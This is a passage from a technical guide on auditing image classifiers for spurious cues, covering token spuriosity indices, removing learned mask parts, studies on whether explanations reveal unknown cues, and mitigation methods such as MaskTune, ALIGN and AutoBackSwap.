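M-TSI = (largest Δ outside the box) / (largest Δ inside the box)

TSI stands for "token spuriosity index", and a value above 1 means that the tokens outside the box have more influence than those inside it. In the earlier example with one object patch and one background patch, removing the background lowers the probability by 0.05 and removing the object lowers it by 0.02. Both indices are therefore 2.5, although neither removal changes the decision.

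Kang and colleagues applied this to the ImageNet validation images. They excluded 11,221 images whose boxes covered more than 160 of the 196 tokens, because these left few tokens outside the boxes. They compared three transformers that shared an architecture but were trained differently: one learned from labels, one (DINO) learned by matching the outputs of a teacher network, and one (MAE) learned by reconstructing hidden patches. The table gives the average M-TSI.

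| Images | Labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models correct (26,317) | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| At least one model wrong (12,458) | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The training method matters, since DINO relied least on tokens outside the box. Among correctly classified images, the ping-pong ball, puck and space bar classes had the highest M-TSI for every model, with averages between 2.6 and 5.0. Kang and colleagues looked at several hundred high-scoring images and found watermarks, people in pictures of sports equipment, boxes that missed part of the object, and objects no larger than one token.

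M-TSI is high for small objects partly because most tokens lie outside their boxes. A box of 20 tokens leaves 176 outside, so the most influential token would be outside 90% of the time even if influence were unrelated to location. A-TSI avoids this by averaging. For correctly classified images with boxes of up to 40 tokens, the label-trained model had an average M-TSI of 0.88 and A-TSI of 0.37. Kang and colleagues prefer M-TSI because averaging can dilute a single strong cue, such as a watermark. Auditors can report both, but should treat either with caution when the influence inside the box is close to zero, because the ratio becomes unstable.

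Removing one patch at a time also misses evidence that several patches share. If any one of ten water patches is enough for the model to make its prediction, removing a single patch doesn't change the prediction, and all ten appear unimportant. A learned mask that hides many patches together can reveal such a group.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the indices against known spurious cues. In a case study on mammograms, they show images in which fine-tuned transformers gave weight to chest fat outside the breast. Step 5 is meant to test leads like these.

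### Removing a learned part

iFAM, the two-stage model of Aniraj and colleagues, does use learned masks, and its design makes step 5 easy. Because all images share the same set of parts, a user can look at a few images, find a part that covers something irrelevant, and remove it from every image without retraining.

When the cat and dog pictures in MetaShift were split into eight parts, one part consistently covered indoor furnishings. Cats appear mostly indoors in the training pictures, so this part made indoor dogs look like cats to the predictor. Removing it raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%. Removing any other part either lowered accuracy or had no effect, so the gain didn't come simply from showing the predictor less of each picture.

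The same method worked for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. One of the eight parts covered the centre of the chest, where collapsed lungs seldom appear but drainage tubes often do. Removing that part raised the worst group's area under the curve from 65.9% to 67.3%. The average over all patients fell from 92.1% to 90.6%, as one might expect after removing a cue that usually predicts the label.

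A second intervention removes individual tokens. For each part, Aniraj and colleagues measured how far its tokens in the training images lie from the part's prototype, then set a cutoff distance that includes 99% of them. At test time, any token beyond the cutoff is treated as background. This helps when the mask includes an unfamiliar object from a new background.

| Intervention | MetaShift, worst group | X-rays, worst group | X-rays, average |
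|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 65.9% | 92.1% |
| Remove one part | 81.7% | 67.3% | 90.6% |
| Remove one part and distant tokens | 83.0% | 69.0% | 91.1% |

In a single-stage model with late masking, the remaining features still carry information from the removed part. This model gained only 1.3 points on MetaShift and nothing on the X-rays.

The MetaShift result partly makes up for a poor choice of setting, since iFAM with four parts reached 88.6% without any intervention. Aniraj and colleagues also suggest choosing which part to remove automatically, by removing each one in turn on validation images. With eight parts to try, one removal may appear to help by chance, so the gain should be measured on images that weren't used to choose the part. The validation set must also include images that break the correlation, such as dogs indoors, or removing the misleading part will appear to lower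 accuracy.

### What the masks can miss

As the two-patch example showed, a mask may leave out a region that the classifier also uses. The background swap in step 5 is therefore worth running even when no mask marks the background, because the swap doesn't depend on the masks.

An outline can't separate a misleading cue on the object from the object itself. If every waterbird in the training set were white, the patches that show the bird's shape would also show its colour, and a mask would keep the same patches whether the classifier used shape or colour. To find out which it used, an auditor would have to change the colour without changing the shape. A related problem arises in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a network can use the face to predict the hair colour. The face would count as core if the auditor outlined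 the whole person, but outlining only the hair would reveal the network's reliance on the face.

The opposite error is to treat all context as spurious. A ping-pong ball may fill only one patch, and a player holding a bat is reasonable evidence that the white dot is a ball. Kang and colleagues' high-scoring classes also include "alp" and "lakeside", which are labels for the scenery. Whether context is acceptable depends on where the classifier will be used. A classifier can rely on players to detect balls in televised matches, but not to sort equipment in a warehouse.

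#### Cues that are missing from the test image

A mask can only keep patches that are in the image, so it cannot show that a decision went wrong because something was absent. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, showed that heatmaps have the same problem. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of training images of sheep, then trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. The test images had no squares, and the network often classified the sheep in them as cows.

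Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, highlighted the sheep in a misclassified test image. To find the training images that most influenced the prediction, Bacha and George then compared the gradient of the loss on the test image with the gradient on each training image. The most influential images showed sheep with red squares. A heatmap of how each pixel affected the similarity between the gradients highlighted the square.

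They did not test a learned mask, but one fitted to the test image would have the same problem, since it could at most show which parts of the sheep looked like a cow. A mask fitted to a training image could keep the square, which is why step 1 includes training images. Adding the square to pictures of cows would then test whether the model relies on the square.

### Do explanations reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

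In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this question by planting cues in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue. Step 5 uses this test for small cues.

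They then compared explanations from the two kinds of network, using heatmaps from four methods, scores for concepts that the user names in advance, and lists of influential training images. Heatmaps could reveal the tag or the stripes if the viewer already suspected them and chose images that contained them, but worked less well for the blur. When the images lacked the cue, none of the methods reliably distinguished a spurious network from a normal one. Heatmaps also highlighted the cue for networks that did not rely on it.

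In one study, 200 participants rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model. Each participant saw either one kind of explanation or only the predictions. None of the explanations helped participants who had not been told about possible cues. Among those who had been told, only concept scores helped, and only when the cues were visible.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test learned masks. Running the classifier on a masked image can confirm that the kept patches preserve its decision, so a mask checked this way is less prone to false alarms. People could still overlook an unfamiliar cue in a masked image. Step 2 may help, since the share of patches outside the outline can flag an image before anyone has guessed the cue, but these experiments do not show whether people would detect more cues this way.

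#### A reply

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations contain more information about unknown cues than Adebayo and colleagues' measures suggest. One of those measures scores a heatmap by its visual similarity to the ideal answer. In Cardozo and colleagues' tests, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 out of 1, so a high score is weak evidence that an explanation is good.

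They replaced the human viewer with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on simple drawn shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and then had to classify the other 60 as spurious or normal. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Explanation | Small square | Stripe | Noise over the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
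| Heatmap | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| Influential training images | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| Concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% |

When the cue was left out of images of its class, heatmaps still gave 84% to 90%, so some trace of the cue remains in the explanations. Cardozo and colleagues agree that people often cannot see such traces.

The reply shows that the information exists, but not that an auditor could use it. The classifier had 140 labelled examples of networks with and without the same cue, and someone who could build those networks would already know which cue to look for. Adebayo and colleagues' practical conclusion still holds for people who don't suspect a particular cue.

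### What to do with a finding

The direct way to stop a model from relying on a confirmed spurious cue is to collect training images that break the correlation, such as waterbirds on land. When such images are rare or expensive, masks can help change how the model is trained instead. The three methods below differ in where their masks come from and how much the user must know about the cue.

#### MaskTune

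*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) hides the parts of each training image that a trained classifier uses most, so that the classifier has to learn from something else. The mask is not learned but computed from a heatmap, by hiding every position whose value is more than two standard deviations above the image's average. The classifier then trains on the masked images for one more pass at a low learning rate. In the paper's tests, longer training or a higher rate made the classifier forget what it had learned.

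| Test | Standard training | MaskTune |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 80.8% | 86.4% |
| CelebA hair colour, worst group | 47.2% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet-9, same-class backgrounds | 89.8% | 91.1% |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 75.6% | 78.6% |

The gain on CelebA shows that the method can help when the spurious cue is on the person, where replacing the background would not remove it. On ImageNet-9, the background gap shrank only from 14.2 to 12.5 points, so most of the reliance on backgrounds remained.

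The Waterbirds baseline is higher than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments because Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues first cleaned the dataset. They removed pictures whose backgrounds already contained other birds and corrected mislabeled species. Worst-group accuracy with standard training rose from the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues reported to 80.8%, a larger gain than MaskTune added afterwards. Data errors can evidently be mistaken for reliance on the background, so an auditor should check the worst group's labels before changing the classifier.

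MaskTune is convenient because it needs no information about the spurious cue, but without that information it can also hide relevant regions. If the classifier already uses the bird, MaskTune hides the bird and may push the classifier towards the water. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues expect it to fail for cues that slightly change every pixel, such as a camera's colour tint.

#### ALIGN

Hong, Chen and colleagues, in *From Attribution to Action*, learn a soft mask and train the classifier to agree with it. Their method, ALIGN, alternates between two updates. The masker lowers

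(f(kept) − f(removed) − 1)² + 10 × sparsity loss + smoothness loss,

where f is the classifier's probability for the true class. The classifier then learns to predict the label while matching its Grad-CAM heatmap to the mask.

They trained on one of four photograph collections and tested on the other three, which gives 12 combinations. ALIGN had the highest accuracy of the five methods in eight of them, but was less accurate than standard training in the other four. When trained on the LabelMe collection and tested on Caltech101, it reached 96.6%, compared with 90.0% for standard training. When trained on SUN09 instead, it reached 65.8%, compared with 73.4%. Its average accuracy over all 12 combinations was 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for standard training.

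The mixed results are consistent with ALIGN's training objective. The masker learns from the classifier's probabilities, so if the classifier relies on water, the mask will tend to include water, and the next update will reinforce that reliance. Hong and colleagues' theoretical argument assumes a mask that separates the object from the background, but the training loss does not guarantee this separation. ALIGN therefore makes little use of an audit's findings unless a person corrects the masks.

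#### Background swapping

Roder and Schweighofer use a person's knowledge of what belongs to the object. For Waterbirds, their method, AutoBackSwap, needs 287 training images in which someone has marked the patches that show the bird. It has three steps:

1. Train a small network on the marked images to separate bird patches from background patches, and apply it to the whole training set.
2. Cut out the birds and fill the holes in the backgrounds with an image-completion network.
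3. Train the classifier on birds pasted onto backgrounds drawn at random from either class.

The mask is learned from human labels instead of the classifier's loss, so it does not show what any classifier relies on. For the same reason, it does not have ALIGN's weakness.

One test used the harsher version of Waterbirds, in which every training bird matches its background. Standard training reached 33.4% accuracy on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues' method, which gives extra weight to the worst group during training, reached only 27.6% because the groups it is meant to protect were missing from the training data. The best competing method reached 79.1% but needed an exact outline of the bird in every training image. AutoBackSwap reached about 92%, which is 13.1 points higher.

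The results varied more on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. In one of the harder versions, AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 72.5%. In the easiest version, it did no better than standard training, reaching 88.9% compared with 89.1%.

The quality of the cut-outs matters more than the quality of the filled backgrounds. Filling the holes with the image's average colour lowered accuracy by only about two points on the harsher Waterbirds. Marking every patch that contained any part of the bird did little harm, but accuracy fell sharply when only patches that the bird filled completely were marked. This is probably because pieces of the bird then stayed in the background pictures, where they appeared behind birds of the other class. Annotators should therefore mark patches they are unsure about.

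AutoBackSwap is the best supported of the three methods if an audit has confirmed reliance on the background. It does not address cues on the object, and it removes useful context because the classifier learns to ignore every background. MaskTune is worth trying for cues on the object or unidentified cues. Each method produces a new classifier, which may rely on a different cue, so steps 1 to 5 have to be repeated on it.
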